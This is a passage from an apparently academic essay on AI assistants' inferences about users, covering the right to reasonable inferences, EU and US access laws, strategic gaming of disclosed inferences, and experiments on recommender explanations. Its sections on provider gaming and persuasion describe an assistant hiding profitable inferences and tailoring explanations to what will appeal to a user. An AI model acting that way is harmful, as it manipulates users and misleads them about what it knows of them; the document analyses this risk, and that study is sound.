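Suppose the assistant's maker had to do this for exhaustion. On the first point, it would have to defend using messages that people wrote to their friends. Wachter and Mittelstadt propose testing whether the harm to privacy from using a source is in proportion to the benefit, and they don't want the company to carry out that test alone. On the second point, the company could say that tired people benefit from fewer interruptions, which is plausible. It would be harder to explain why the same inference should also help decide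 which advertisements she sees. On the third, it would need accuracy figures for exhaustion, not just an overall figure like those from the small trials of the general user model, because a system that is excellent at guessing that someone is planning a trip could be poor at guessing that she is exhausted.

At a minimum, the company would have to reveal what it intended to infer and why, how much it relied on stand-ins for sensitive traits, and any connection people would not expect, such as judging creditworthiness by how someone clicks. Early experiments would be exempt, because a company has to try out a method before it can show that the method works.

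The idea had a precedent in German law. Section 28b of the former Federal Data Protection Act, introduced in 2009, governed the scoring of people by statistical prediction. It required a scientifically sound method and data relevant to the prediction. A company could not base a score solely on someone's address, and it had to tell the person if it used their address at all. Those rules are no longer in force, but they show that a legislature can write such requirements in a few lines, at least for one well-understood type of prediction.

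The second half of the right would apply after the company has drawn an inference. The person could object that the inference is inaccurate or rests on unreliable or invasive data, and she could add information of her own. If the inference can be checked, such as whether she owns a home, Wachter and Mittelstadt expect the company to correct the record, since it also benefits from accurate data. A borrower predicted to default on a loan within five years could contest the method or the evidence, but nobody can yet prove the prediction false, and the company may hear her objection and still keep the prediction.

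They accept this because they don't want to take decisions away from private companies. The compromise is sensible for a bank, since a borrower can hardly be the judge of her own creditworthiness, but it fits an assistant less well. If the woman has explained that she was in Tokyo, it would be strange for the maker to keep the right to treat her as exhausted when the assistant manages her own phone.

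### Objections to the right

One objection is that "reasonable" is vague. Two of the three justifications depend on what is acceptable, and people disagree about that. Wachter and Mittelstadt reject users' expectations as the test, because a practice can become common without being justifiable. This puts them somewhat at odds with contextual integrity, which starts from the existing norms of a setting. They hope instead for a dialogue between companies, the people those companies assess and society at large. Negligence law has long relied on a similarly vague standard, the "reasonable person", but courts gave that phrase its meaning over many cases. Until they did the same here, companies would not know what they had to show. Outside review would help, and Wachter and Mittelstadt suggest that the assessment could form part of the impact assessments that the GDPR already requires for risky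 processing, provided somebody independent examined them.

A more practical objection is the cost of complying. The proposal limits this cost by covering only high-risk inferences deployed at scale, and a lender that predicts one thing about millions of people could comply fairly easily. A language model, however, has no fixed list of things to predict. A general user model may infer that one person is distracted by ice cream recipes and another is unhappy at work, and its designers could not have justified either inference in advance because they anticipated neither. A company could instead justify broad categories of inference, such as moods or health, and block those it could not defend. That would be cheaper, but the statistical evidence would describe each category as a whole, and a user would want to know about the specific inference made about her.

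Companies also object that openness would expose trade secrets. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive protects information that has commercial value because it is secret, if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it so. Wachter and Mittelstadt think this definition is broad enough to cover customer profiles and inferences as well as algorithms, and they fear it could block the right they propose. Some companies will add that people who know how a system judges them can game it. Both objections are much stronger against disclosing the method than against disclosing the inference. If an assistant told a woman it had inferred that she was tired, a competitor would learn very little about how the assistant works. The justifications would reveal more because they concern the method itself, but a regulator could examine them in confidence.

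The last objection is that existing law is enough. The GDPR requires companies to process data fairly, keep it accurate and collect no more than they need for a stated purpose. Wachter and Mittelstadt reply that these principles seem to govern only inputs, and that companies choose their own purposes and tend to describe them very broadly. In a similar earlier debate, *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) disputed the common claim that the GDPR would entitle people to an explanation of every automated decision. Other scholars answered that the GDPR's plain text supports such a right, although no article has that name. The Court of Justice has since addressed the question, and its rulings have made parts of Wachter and Mittelstadt's 2019 analysis out of date.

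### What the Court of Justice has decided since

The court has largely settled that an inference is personal data. In a 2023 case about the credit agency CRIF, it said that personal data includes information produced by processing, such as an assessment of someone's creditworthiness. It also held that the "copy" a person can request under the GDPR must be a faithful and intelligible reproduction of all their data, which goes further than the summary it had accepted in *YS*. If an assistant stores the sentence "user is exhausted", its maker would now find it hard to argue that the user has no right to see it.

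*OT* (2022) concerned inferences that nobody had drawn yet. A Lithuanian law required the head of a publicly funded body to declare his private interests, and an official website would publish the declaration, including the name of his spouse or partner, which can reveal a person's sexual orientation. The GDPR gives extra protection to data that reveals such traits or concerns health, and generally forbids companies to process it without explicit consent or another specific justification. The court held that this protection also applies when the data reveals the trait only indirectly, through comparison or deduction. In a 2024 ruling on the online sale of medicines, it treated customers' orders as health data even though the medicines might have been for somebody else, so the protection can apply even when the inference is uncertain.

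The effect on assistants could be large. A possible chronic illness, which a model might infer from the word "again" in Alice's email, is clearly health data. Ordinary tiredness is a borderline case, but a record of exhaustion over several weeks probably is clearly health data. If the inference concerns health, the company usually needs the user's explicit consent before drawing it, and showing it to her afterwards does not replace that consent. It is hard to know where to stop, because almost any inbox contains something from which a capable model could deduce a person's health, religion or politics. Taken literally, *OT* might make the whole inbox sensitive, and companies would respond by asking everyone to consent to everything.

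In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment found her credit inadequate. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement, but it might be enough to tell her to what extent different data about her would have led to a different outcome. The word "actually" means that the explanation has to be faithful to the process used.

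The court also ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must hand the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against that of the person requesting access. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The ruling addresses much of what Wachter and Mittelstadt feared in 2019.

But the explanation is only available for automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Muting a phone or suggesting that a meeting be moved almost certainly doesn't qualify. If an employer's system automatically cut a worker's shifts because it had inferred that she was exhausted, she would have a strong claim to an explanation. Even then, she would learn how the system reached its conclusion, but the company would not have to show that it was entitled to judge her by her messages. The right to reasonable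 inferences was designed to require that justification.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to simplify the EU's technology laws. A leaked early draft would have reversed much of *OT* by limiting the extra protection to data that directly reveals a sensitive trait, but the Commission left this out of the published version. It did propose letting companies refuse access requests, or charge for them, when people abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. That could affect a user who wants her profile as evidence in a dispute with her employer, which is one of the better reasons to ask for it.

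### Emotion recognition and typed text

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules for systems that infer emotions. Since February 2025 it has banned them in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere it treats them as high-risk, which brings duties such as testing and documentation. Organisations that use these systems must also inform the people exposed to them. The act as adopted set August 2026 as the start date for both this duty and the high-risk duties, but a companion proposal in the digital omnibus sought to postpone the high-risk duties, to December 2027 at the latest.

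Most of what an assistant does when it reads its user's moods falls outside these rules. The act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data", which means data from the technical processing of their physical or behavioural characteristics. That includes faces and voices but not the words of an email. The Commission's guidelines on the bans, published in February 2025, confirm that analysing sentiment in writing falls outside the ban, but they treat the way a person types as biometric.

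Suppose a worker hints in a message to a colleague that she is miserable. The ban applies if her employer's software infers this from her tone of voice as she dictates the message or from the rhythm of her keystrokes as she types it, but not if it infers this from her choice of words. The inference and its likely effect on her are the same in all three cases. Language models have made the distinction harder to defend, because they can infer a great deal from ordinary prose.

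Exhaustion also falls outside the act's definition of emotion recognition because it is a physical state. The act's recitals, which explain how to interpret it, list emotions such as sadness, anger and shame, and exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue. They give the example of systems that detect tiredness in pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. So the assistant in the running example would not be an emotion recognition system even if it inferred the woman's exhaustion from the sound of her yawning, but it would be one if it inferred from her voice that she was sad.

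Where the duty to inform applies, it requires only that people be told the system is operating, which is the first of the five things an assistant could disclose. The act does not add a right to know what the system has inferred about them, such as that they are sad.

### California and Connecticut

The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR, so users depend on state law. The California Consumer Privacy Act, in force since 2020, counts inferences as personal information if a business draws them to create a profile of someone's characteristics, such as their preferences, psychological trends, behaviour or abilities. A member of the state assembly asked the Attorney General whether people had a right to see inferences that a business had generated internally. His 2022 opinion concluded that they did, unless an exception applied, because the right covers information collected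 "about" a person, not only information collected from them. The opinion added that the Act doesn't require businesses to disclose trade secrets.

The California Attorney General's *Opinion No. 20-303* (2022) rejects this argument. The law gives people a right to information collected *about* them, which is wider than information collected *from* them. Under the opinion, a business must disclose an inference that meets two conditions. The business must have drawn it from one of the kinds of information listed in the law, which are broad enough to cover nearly anything. It must also have used the inference to create a profile, meaning to predict a characteristic of the consumer. A business that works out a customer's nine-digit postal code to deliver a parcel and then deletes it has not created a profile. A guess about someone's propensities is part of a profile, so the business must disclose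 it.

Oddly, a business must disclose an inference it draws from public records but need not hand over the records themselves. A person may therefore learn what the business has concluded about her without seeing the evidence that would expose a mistake.

According to the California Attorney General's opinion, a business may withhold its algorithm as a trade secret but must normally disclose the algorithm's "individualized products", such as an inference about a consumer. When the state was drafting its regulations, several businesses warned that disclosing inferences would reveal their trade secrets, but none gave a concrete example. A business that withholds an inference as a trade secret must prove that it is one, and a blanket claim that the information is "proprietary" is not enough. Courts may find the opinion persuasive but do not have to follow it. Consumers cannot sue over a refusal,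 because the act lets them sue only over certain data breaches and leaves all other enforcement to public officials.

Connecticut wrote the right into its statute. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 25-113* (2025), in effect since July 1, 2026, gives people access to their personal data, including "any inferences about the consumer derived from such personal data". This is broader than California's law, which covers only inferences that go into a profile. According to Byte Back's *Connecticut Enacts Significant Amendments to State's Data Privacy Law* (2025), the old right of access arguably covered inferences already, so the change may matter mainly because companies can no longer dispute this. A business can still refuse if access would reveal a trade secret.

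The act also covers profiling, the automated evaluation of people, when it contributes to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. A person can question the result, learn the reason for it and review the data behind it, "if feasible". If the decision was about housing, they can also correct the data and have the business decide again. These rights are close to the second half of Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal, though only housing applicants get a new decision. Connecticut does not adopt anything like the first half, which would require the company to justify the inference in advance.

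Another change comes close to contextual integrity. Under the 2025 act, a company needed consent to use data for a "material new purpose" that was neither necessary for nor compatible with the purposes it had disclosed. Judging this means considering what the person could reasonably expect and the context in which the company collected the data. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Consumer Privacy and Protection* (2026) deleted the word "material" from October 1, 2026, so small changes of purpose count as well. A company that began using a user's calendar to study her sleep could well need new consent.

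### What the exhausted user could demand

The woman with the muted phone could live in Berlin, Los Angeles or Hartford. We assume that in each city the law covers the company and that the company has stored its inference as text.

| | Germany | California | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must tell her before she asks | That it uses her messages and calendar, and why | Which categories of information it collects, and why | Which categories of data it processes, and why |
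| What she can request | A faithful copy of her data, including the inference | The inference, if it forms part of a profile | Any inference derived from her data |
| Time the company has to answer | One month, or three for complex requests | 45 days, or 90 with an extension | 45 days, or 90 with an extension |
| Explanation of why it muted her phone | Probably none | Probably none | Probably none |
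| Effect of a trade secret claim | An authority or court weighs it against her interest | The company must prove it | The company may refuse, but she can appeal |

If she wrote to the company on December 7, 2026, she could expect a reply by about January 7 in Berlin and January 21 in the two American cities. With extensions, the company could take until early March in all three cities, long after the three o'clock meeting. That delay is reasonable for a company that has to search its records for a former customer, but an assistant can retrieve an inference in seconds, as it did to mute the phone.

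These rights also don't suit a system that draws new conclusions every day. Connecticut entitles her to one free answer every twelve months, and a California business need not answer more than two requests in that time. The GDPR sets no number, but a company can refuse requests that are clearly excessive. She can therefore inspect her profile occasionally, but she can't see an inference soon enough to stop the assistant from acting on it.

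It is also uncertain what she can do with the answer. Suppose that her copy contains the line "user is exhausted; confidence 70%". All three laws give her some right to correct inaccurate data. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) applies this right to assistants with memories. In its example, a man who cannot eat gluten asks for a bakery that makes a good sponge cake, for a friend, and the system concludes that he has got over his allergy. The paper rightly treats this as a straightforward problem of accuracy, because he can say whether he is allergic. The inference that the woman is exhausted is closer to the examiner's comments in *Nowak*. She can correct the record of where she was that week, and a well-designed system would then revise its conclusion. It is unclear, at least in Germany, whether she could compel it to do so.

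What a company must disclose also depends on how it stores the inference. Loomba and Leong point out that an assistant's saved notes usually sit in storage that the company can search like any other database, so the usual duties of access and deletion may well apply to them. If a user model exists only as activity inside a neural network, the company may have no written statement to hand over. California amended its law in 2024 to specify that personal information can exist inside AI systems capable of outputting it, which rules out the argument that only conventional records count. But a company that never writes its inferences down, or deletes them within minutes, will have little to disclose when a user requests them. Strong access rights could therefore encourage companies to build assistants that are harder to inspect.

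The law in the three places differs most if her employer provides the assistant. Connecticut's act exempts data that a company processes about its workers as workers, so she might have no right to see the inference. California gives employees the same right of access as other consumers. In Germany, the GDPR applies in full to employers. The AI Act also forbids them to infer her emotions from her face or voice, but it doesn't stop them from looking for signs of exhaustion in her emails.

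State privacy laws can apply to small companies too. California's act mostly covers businesses with large revenues or a great deal of personal data, but according to Covington's *Connecticut Legislature Amends Its Privacy Statute* (2025), Connecticut's amendments removed the minimum number of consumers for businesses that process sensitive data. A start-up whose assistant infers users' illnesses would therefore have to answer their requests even if it had only a few hundred users.

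## Models of how users could game a disclosed inference

Companies may keep their inferences to themselves to prevent gaming, as well as to protect trade secrets. Gaming means changing one's behaviour to make a system infer something false for one's own benefit. For instance, a worker who wants a lighter schedule could send a few messages at 2 a.m. to make her employer's assistant infer that she is exhausted. How often people would do this depends on its benefits and drawbacks for them.

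### What a user weighs up

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, start from the finding that students whose parents own many books tend to do well at school. If a college used this to choose applicants, parents could fill their attics with unread books. The paper models the problem as a game between two players. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people according to their observable features. Contestant sees the rule and may change those features, at a cost, before Jury applies it. Contestant's best choice is

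Δ(*x*) = argmax<sub>*y*</sub> [*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)]

In this formula, *x* is the person's original features, *y* is the features she could show instead, and *c*(*x*, *y*) is the cost of the change. *f*(*y*) is +1 if the rule accepts *y* and −1 if it rejects it. The formula gives the *y* that leaves her best off after subtracting the cost. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so someone facing rejection changes her features only if she can gain acceptance at a cost below 2. Everyone else keeps their original features.

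Jury wants its decisions to be correct for people's original features, and it can plan for gaming because it knows how much trouble gaming is for them. Suppose people need help if their distress is above 6 on a scale of 10, and getting help is worth the trouble of exaggerating by up to two points. If Jury publishes a threshold of 6, everyone above 4 will find it worthwhile to reach it. If it publishes a threshold of 8, only people above 6 will, so help goes to those who need it.

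Raising the threshold is hard on honest people, because a user whose distress is 7 now has to overstate it to get help she needs. This solution also works only if exaggerating is equally difficult for everyone. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, estimated from a field experiment in Kenya that people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found gaming 2.5 times easier than people at the 10th. A higher threshold would shut out people who need help but are bad at exaggerating.

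Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to compute a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple structure, as they do in this example. They also proved that, for costs in general, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so computer scientists believe no efficient method exists. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that it can be hard even to find a rule that no small change would improve.

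Hardt and colleagues also doubt that secrecy is a reliable defence, because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its results. An assistant is unusually easy to probe because its user can rephrase a message as often as she likes and see what changes. If the screen shows "distressed (70%)", she can see which wordings raise the number.

### Correction and deception

A hypothetical assistant offers a same-day appointment with a counsellor when it infers that a user's distress is above a threshold. Of its 100 users, 20 need an appointment. The assistant offers one to 16 of them and, by mistake, to 8 others. Its maker then starts showing users the inference and the evidence for it. Three of the four users the assistant had missed now correct the inference. Some users who don't need an appointment also fake distress.

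| | Before disclosure | After, if 12 feign | After, if 2 feign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in need who get an appointment | 16 of 20 (80%) | 19 of 20 (95%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Other users who get one | 8 | 20 | 10 |
| Share of recipients who are in need | 67% | 49% | 66% |

If twelve people feign distress, about half the appointments go to people who don't need them. If only two do, the share of recipients in need hardly changes, and three more people get help.

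The assistant cannot easily distinguish the three from the twelve, because all fifteen tell it that they are more distressed than it had inferred. The two groups differ in whether the assistant's new inference is true. In Hardt and colleagues' model too, someone whom Jury would have wrongly rejected makes its decisions more accurate by getting accepted. To measure the damage from a disclosure, a designer therefore needs to know how many users made the assistant's inferences less accurate, not just how many changed their behaviour.

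The table assumes that the maker can provide an appointment for everyone who qualifies. If twelve people feign distress, that means 39 appointments instead of 24. If the maker has only 24 and draws lots, about 12 of the 20 people in need will get one, compared with 16 before the disclosure. If only two people feign distress, about 16 will get one, so the three corrections produce no overall gain. Disclosure might free some places, though, if any of the eight users chosen by mistake reply that they are fine.

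Most of what a personal assistant does involves no such competition. If the woman with the muted phone fools her assistant into inferring that she is rested, it will interrupt her more. If she wants more interruptions, she can turn her notifications back on. She gains nothing from the false inference, so even a slight inconvenience is enough to deter her.

People have a reason to deceive an assistant when it rations something, such as appointments or time off, or when it protects them against their will. Someone whose assistant blocks large purchases when it infers he is drunk will try to seem sober, and a teenager may try to seem older to a chatbot that predicts its users' ages.

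Governments that ration welfare already face this problem. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey, to look poorer. They also cite a case in Colombia, where local officials learned a programme's eligibility rule and the resulting manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

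### Gaming as a reason for secrecy

Legal scholars have debated whether such cases justify keeping algorithms secret. In *The Algorithm Game*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) describe how people change their behaviour to get better treatment and how designers adjust their systems in response. They find that the law encourages some of these changes on both sides and discourages others, with mixed effects on accuracy, fairness, efficiency and autonomy.

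Cofone and Strandburg argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019) that companies and governments invoke gaming far too readily. They say gaming does harm only if the system relies on a clue loosely connected to what matters, people can feasibly change that clue, and the resulting decision is wrong. An applicant for a shelf-stacking job who learns that the employer's algorithm favours tall people cannot change her height, but she can point out that short people reach the lower shelves more easily. Someone who starts paying debts on time after learning that it improves a credit score becomes a better borrower.

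Cofone and Strandburg add that machine-learning systems combine many features in complicated ways, so changing one of them rarely changes the result. A company can also reveal which features it uses but keep their exact weights secret, as banks do.

These arguments work well for credit scores but less well for assistants. Cofone and Strandburg treat false data as a minor problem because decision makers can usually get their data from third parties, whereas an assistant gets much of its data from the user. They describe an employee's promise to work hard if promoted as "cheap talk", from which the employer learns little because anyone can say it. Typing "I can't cope this week" to an assistant is just as easy. The complexity of a language model offers little protection either, because it can interpret plain sentences. Users can guess how that sentence would affect its inferences without knowing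 how it weighs a thousand features.

For the same reason, secrecy would not help the counselling service much, since anyone who wants an appointment can guess that claiming to be distressed will improve their chances. The service would do better to check claims in a way that is harder to game, such as a short call with a nurse.

Secrecy matters more when the assistant relies on clues that users would not guess. "You seem distressed" does not show users how to seem more distressed, but "You wrote after 1 a.m. on three nights" does. But the same detail would let a user who had been in Tokyo on those nights see that the assistant had used the wrong time zone.

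### When openness helps the system's owner

A company isn't necessarily worse off for publishing its rule, even if people exploit it. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) models a firm that wants to hire talented people and observes two features of each applicant. The first makes workers more productive, as a training course might, and is easier for talented people to acquire. The second is only correlated with talent and is very easy to fake.

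While the algorithm is secret, applicants don't know what the second feature is and can't fake it, so talented applicants stand out without much training. Once the firm publishes the algorithm, everyone fakes the second feature and it becomes useless, so talented applicants have to train more to stand out. The firm loses a clue but may gain better workers. It can benefit even when the clue was strong, because a strong clue gave talented applicants little reason to train. The applicants have to do the extra training, and in most of the cases where the firm prefers openness, they prefer secrecy.

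This result depends on the criteria rewarding something worth improving. If an employer rewarded workers for being well rested and published its criteria, some of them might go to bed earlier. But an assistant that offered counselling to the most distressed users would reward them for becoming more distressed. When an assistant allocates help by need, gaming can make a clue useless without producing any useful effort.

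Secrecy can also make it harder for a system to learn. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study a system that classifies people one after another and updates its rule as it goes. In the standard model, the system publishes its current rule, and people who cannot satisfy it leave their features alone, so the system observes their true features. If the system hides the rule, people guess it from earlier ones, and some change their features but still fail to satisfy it, which makes the data misleading.

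In the worst case, hiding the rule multiplies the system's mistakes by roughly 1/(1 − γ), where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when people give more weight to older rules. If γ is 0.9, the system makes about ten times as many mistakes. In other cases, the multiplier is the number of different sets of features that people could disguise as the same set.

*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) explores a compromise in which a system's owner reveals several possible rules but uses only one. In a simulation, a system that ignored gaming was right 62.9% of the time, and one that planned for gaming and published its rule was right 88.4%. Accuracy rose to 94.5% with two possible rules and 99.2% with three. This might suit a spam filter, but it fits badly with faithful disclosure, because a user shown three patterns that might have led an assistant to infer exhaustion would not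 know which one to correct.

### How people behave when an algorithm is learning from them

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people adapt to an algorithm as these models assume. They built a music player, recruited 750 people to use it and analysed the behaviour of 657. They told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general population's tastes. After a warm-up session, they told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song. A third group received no such information. The player actually chose songs at random throughout, so differences between the groups came from what people believed.

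In the five-minute session that followed, participants who thought likes mattered rated an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 among those who thought listening time mattered. People who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who didn't, and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds. However, telling people what the algorithm tracked had no significant effect on their average listening time.

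Cen and colleagues conclude that people act strategically. They argue that participants were not just trying to please the researchers, because those who were told about listening time also gave fewer likes, even though their instructions never mentioned likes. That is a fair argument, but one result suggests that people were not calculating very carefully. Participants who expected recommendations had more to gain from using information about the algorithm, so it should have mattered more to them. The experiment found no clear sign that it did.

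The researchers also asked participants whether they ever tried to "talk" to everyday algorithms or hide things from them. About 47% described clearly strategic behaviour, 28% did not, and the rest gave unclear answers. These figures are rough because ChatGPT sorted the answers. Some people hid embarrassing searches with private browsing. Others wanted to help the algorithm, much as participants in a trial of SpotMe, a proactive assistant, changed how they clicked and spoke to help it. One music listener gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they loved punk and wanted to hear more of it. The rating was false, but it helped the algorithm correctly infer the listener's taste, so it was closer to correction than to gaming.

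People also try to influence what algorithms do for others. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) surveyed 100 people, 32 of whom said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to affect other people's feeds. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) studied a similar motive with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Across five studies, people changed their behaviour to teach an AI the habits they wanted it to have. TRIADS, a data science institute at the researchers' university, WashU, describes an earlier experiment by the team with 213 participants. Those who believed they were training an AI rejected unfair offers more often, which meant giving up money. However, the payouts in the later studies were only $1 to $6, according to WashU.

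People can adapt their behaviour to a system's criteria without being told what they are. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. In one, 513 people imagined applying to a college. Those who expected an AI to assess them described their approach as more analytical than those who expected a human to (6.00 against 5.59 on a seven-point scale) and as less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82). The researchers had not told them what the AI valued, and participants assumed that it would prefer analytical people. An assistant's maker may therefore change users' behaviour just by announcing that the assistant draws inferences. If the maker keeps the criteria secret, users may adapt to the wrong ones.

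The Kenyan experiment comes closest to a rationed benefit, because participants could earn money by fooling the system. Björkegren and colleagues recruited 1,557 people to install an app that predicted traits such as income from how they used their phones, then offered some of them up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed, for instance, that they were high earners. Telling participants how the app made its guesses reduced the predictive performance of standard algorithms by 23% on average. The loss was about 8% for algorithms that accounted for how easily people could fake each kind of behaviour. For example, sending more texts is easier than receiving more calls, which depends on other people.

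Those percentages may not apply to a language model reading someone's messages. The app predicted income poorly even before anyone tried to fool it, since phone use explained only about 2% of the variation between people. But the remedy is still useful, because a system that relies on evidence that is hard to fake can safely disclose more.

### Gaming by the provider

Companies can also game disclosure by choosing which inferences to show. Suppose an assistant has inferred that a user likes short answers, that he writes well, and that he spends more freely late at night. Showing him the first would be harmless and showing him the second would flatter him, but the third may be profitable only if he doesn't know about it. A profile page that listed only the first two would be accurate, but it could mislead him more than no page would, because he might think he had seen everything.

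Users would struggle to notice that an assistant had left out an inference, because nobody has a list of everything it might infer. A used-car buyer, by contrast, knows that every car has a mileage and is suspicious if an advertisement leaves it out. Outsiders can look for missing inferences, as auditors of advertising settings do.

Users may not penalise companies for hidden influence either. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants ranked options with advice from an AI. When the AI adapted its advice to their context, they reconsidered their rankings more often and moved them closer to the AI's, but they did not rate the AI any better or worse. A company that used inferences to steer people this way would see their decisions change but not its satisfaction scores. The paper contrasts this with flattering assistants, which people trust and prefer even when the advice makes them behave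 less constructively. These findings suggest that a company could gain from showing users flattering inferences and lose little by using others without disclosing them.

*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) likewise found that people did not retaliate against pricing algorithms that might use their private data. It also found that the threat of a data leak made people less willing to use personalised AI only when they didn't know how likely a leak was. A company that states a risk precisely may therefore put off fewer users than it fears.

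Cofone and Strandburg expect decision makers to exaggerate the danger of gaming when secrecy benefits them. A company whose system relies on weak clues has a real problem with gaming, but the weakness is also embarrassing, and the company can use gaming as an excuse to hide it. One way to test the excuse is to ask what a user could gain by faking. Someone who feigns distress may take an appointment from a person who needs it, but someone who pretends to be thrifty after learning that an assistant has noticed his late-night spending only makes himself harder to exploit.

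## Experiments with explained recommendations and advertisements

A company can test whether disclosing its inferences would lose it customers. Since 2000, researchers have run experiments of this kind on recommender systems, which predict what films, books or products a person will like. Marketing researchers have run similar experiments on messages that tell people why they are seeing an advertisement. Recommender systems and advertising systems both act on guesses about what a person wants, as an assistant does.

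### What an explanation is for

*Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* (Tintarev and Masthoff, 2012) lists seven aims an explanation can serve. The table applies them to the woman whose assistant muted her phone and proposed moving her three o'clock meeting to Thursday.

| Aim | What a successful explanation would achieve |
|---|---|
| Transparency | She understands why her phone is silent |
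| Scrutability | She can tell the assistant that it is wrong |
| Trust | She has more confidence in the assistant |
| Effectiveness | She makes a good decision about the meeting |
| Persuasiveness | She agrees to move the meeting |
| Efficiency | She decides faster |
| Satisfaction | She finds the assistant easier or more pleasant to use |

An explanation's persuasiveness often conflicts with its effectiveness, meaning how well it helps the user decide. Suppose an assistant suggests that a user move a client meeting to Thursday, but the client is leaving on Wednesday for a month. "You've had three late nights, and Thursday is free" might well persuade her to move the meeting, and she would regret it. Mentioning the client's trip as well would help her decide but make her less likely to agree. An experimenter who only counted how often users agreed would therefore favor the less helpful message.

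An explanation can also be effective without being transparent. Tintarev and Masthoff point out that "It is a funny comedy" may help someone choose a film even if the system picked it because people with similar tastes had liked it. The explanation would then be a useful description of the film but an unfaithful account of why the system recommended it.

To measure effectiveness, they use a method that Bilgic and Mooney introduced in 2005. A person rates an item after reading only the explanation, then tries the item and rates it again. If she gives a film 6 beforehand and 4 afterwards, the explanation led her to overrate it by 2 points. A smaller gap means the explanation helped her judge the film more accurately.

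### Persuading people and helping them judge

In 2000, Herlocker and colleagues began this line of research by measuring how persuasive different explanations were. They asked 78 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation website, to imagine that they had a free evening and money for a cinema ticket. Each user saw 21 recommendations, each with a different explanation, and rated how likely they were to see the film. The most persuasive explanation was a simple bar chart of how people with similar tastes had rated the film. According to Tintarev and Masthoff, mentioning a favourite actor or actress also had a strong effect, but responses varied widely, probably because some people care about actors more than others.

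Bilgic and Mooney then tested whether persuasive explanations helped people choose well. They had 34 people rate recommended books, first from the explanation alone and then after reading more about each book, as a substitute for reading the book itself. A chart of similar people's ratings, the kind of explanation that had persuaded MovieLens users, led participants to overrate the books. Participants judged more accurately when the explanation listed either words from the book's description that matched their tastes or the books they had rated earlier that most influenced the recommendation. Both lists show users something about how the system models them, and the list of earlier ratings also shows them the evidence.

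In four studies with films and cameras, Tintarev and Masthoff found that personalised descriptions made people's judgements less accurate, though people may have liked them better. They had expected more personal explanations to be more helpful. Software wrote short descriptions of each item, some of which concentrated on the features that mattered to the particular participant. In two of the experiments, participants read online reviews as a substitute for trying the item, and in another they watched the films.

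That result should worry designers of assistants, because a language model can easily tailor an explanation to its reader. If it has inferred that a user feels guilty about neglecting her health, it can present a quiet morning as a matter of health. She might find the explanation satisfying and be less able to judge whether the quiet morning was a good idea. An assistant can therefore disclose one inference about her while relying on a second, undisclosed inference about what will appeal to her.

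### An art recommender

Trust and acceptance can also diverge. *The effects of transparency on trust in and acceptance of a content-based art recommender* (Cramer, Evers and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which 60 people used a system that recommended works from the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam based on their ratings of other works. Each person used one of three versions. The first gave no reasons. The second had a "why?" link under each recommendation, which opened a list of properties, such as the artist or theme, that the work shared with works the person had liked. The third showed, as a percentage, how sure the system was that the person would be interested.

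Participants chose six works for a short presentation about their own taste in art. Those who could ask "why?" accepted more of the system's recommendations but did not trust it more. Showing a confidence percentage affected neither acceptance nor trust. If that holds for assistants, adding "(70%)" to an inference would help a user little unless the assistant also told her what the estimate was based on.

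More acceptance is not necessarily good, since people might simply have found the reasons persuasive. A companion paper on the same recommender, *The effects of transparency on perceived and actual competence of a content-based recommender* (Cramer, Wielinga and colleagues, 2008), is somewhat reassuring. It compared how competent people thought the system was with how competent it really was, and found that the two were related only among people who saw the reasons.

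Tintarev and Masthoff object that this study did not measure whether explanations led to better decisions. It compared the features the system used with the features people mentioned when they explained their favourite choices, so "competence" meant how well the system had modelled its user. They are right, but the quality of the user model is what matters to someone who wants to know whether an assistant understands her, and the explanations helped people assess it.

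These participants spent between 45 minutes and three hours with the system, much longer than in most experiments of this kind. They had also told it what they liked by rating works themselves. A user who gave three Rembrandt paintings top marks is unlikely to be upset by the inference that she likes Rembrandt.

### Grades lower than expected

People have more reason to care about an explanation when they dislike the result. In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) studied 103 people in an online course who had each submitted an essay and graded it themselves. Other students then graded the essays, and an algorithm adjusted those grades to correct for harsh, lenient or careless graders.

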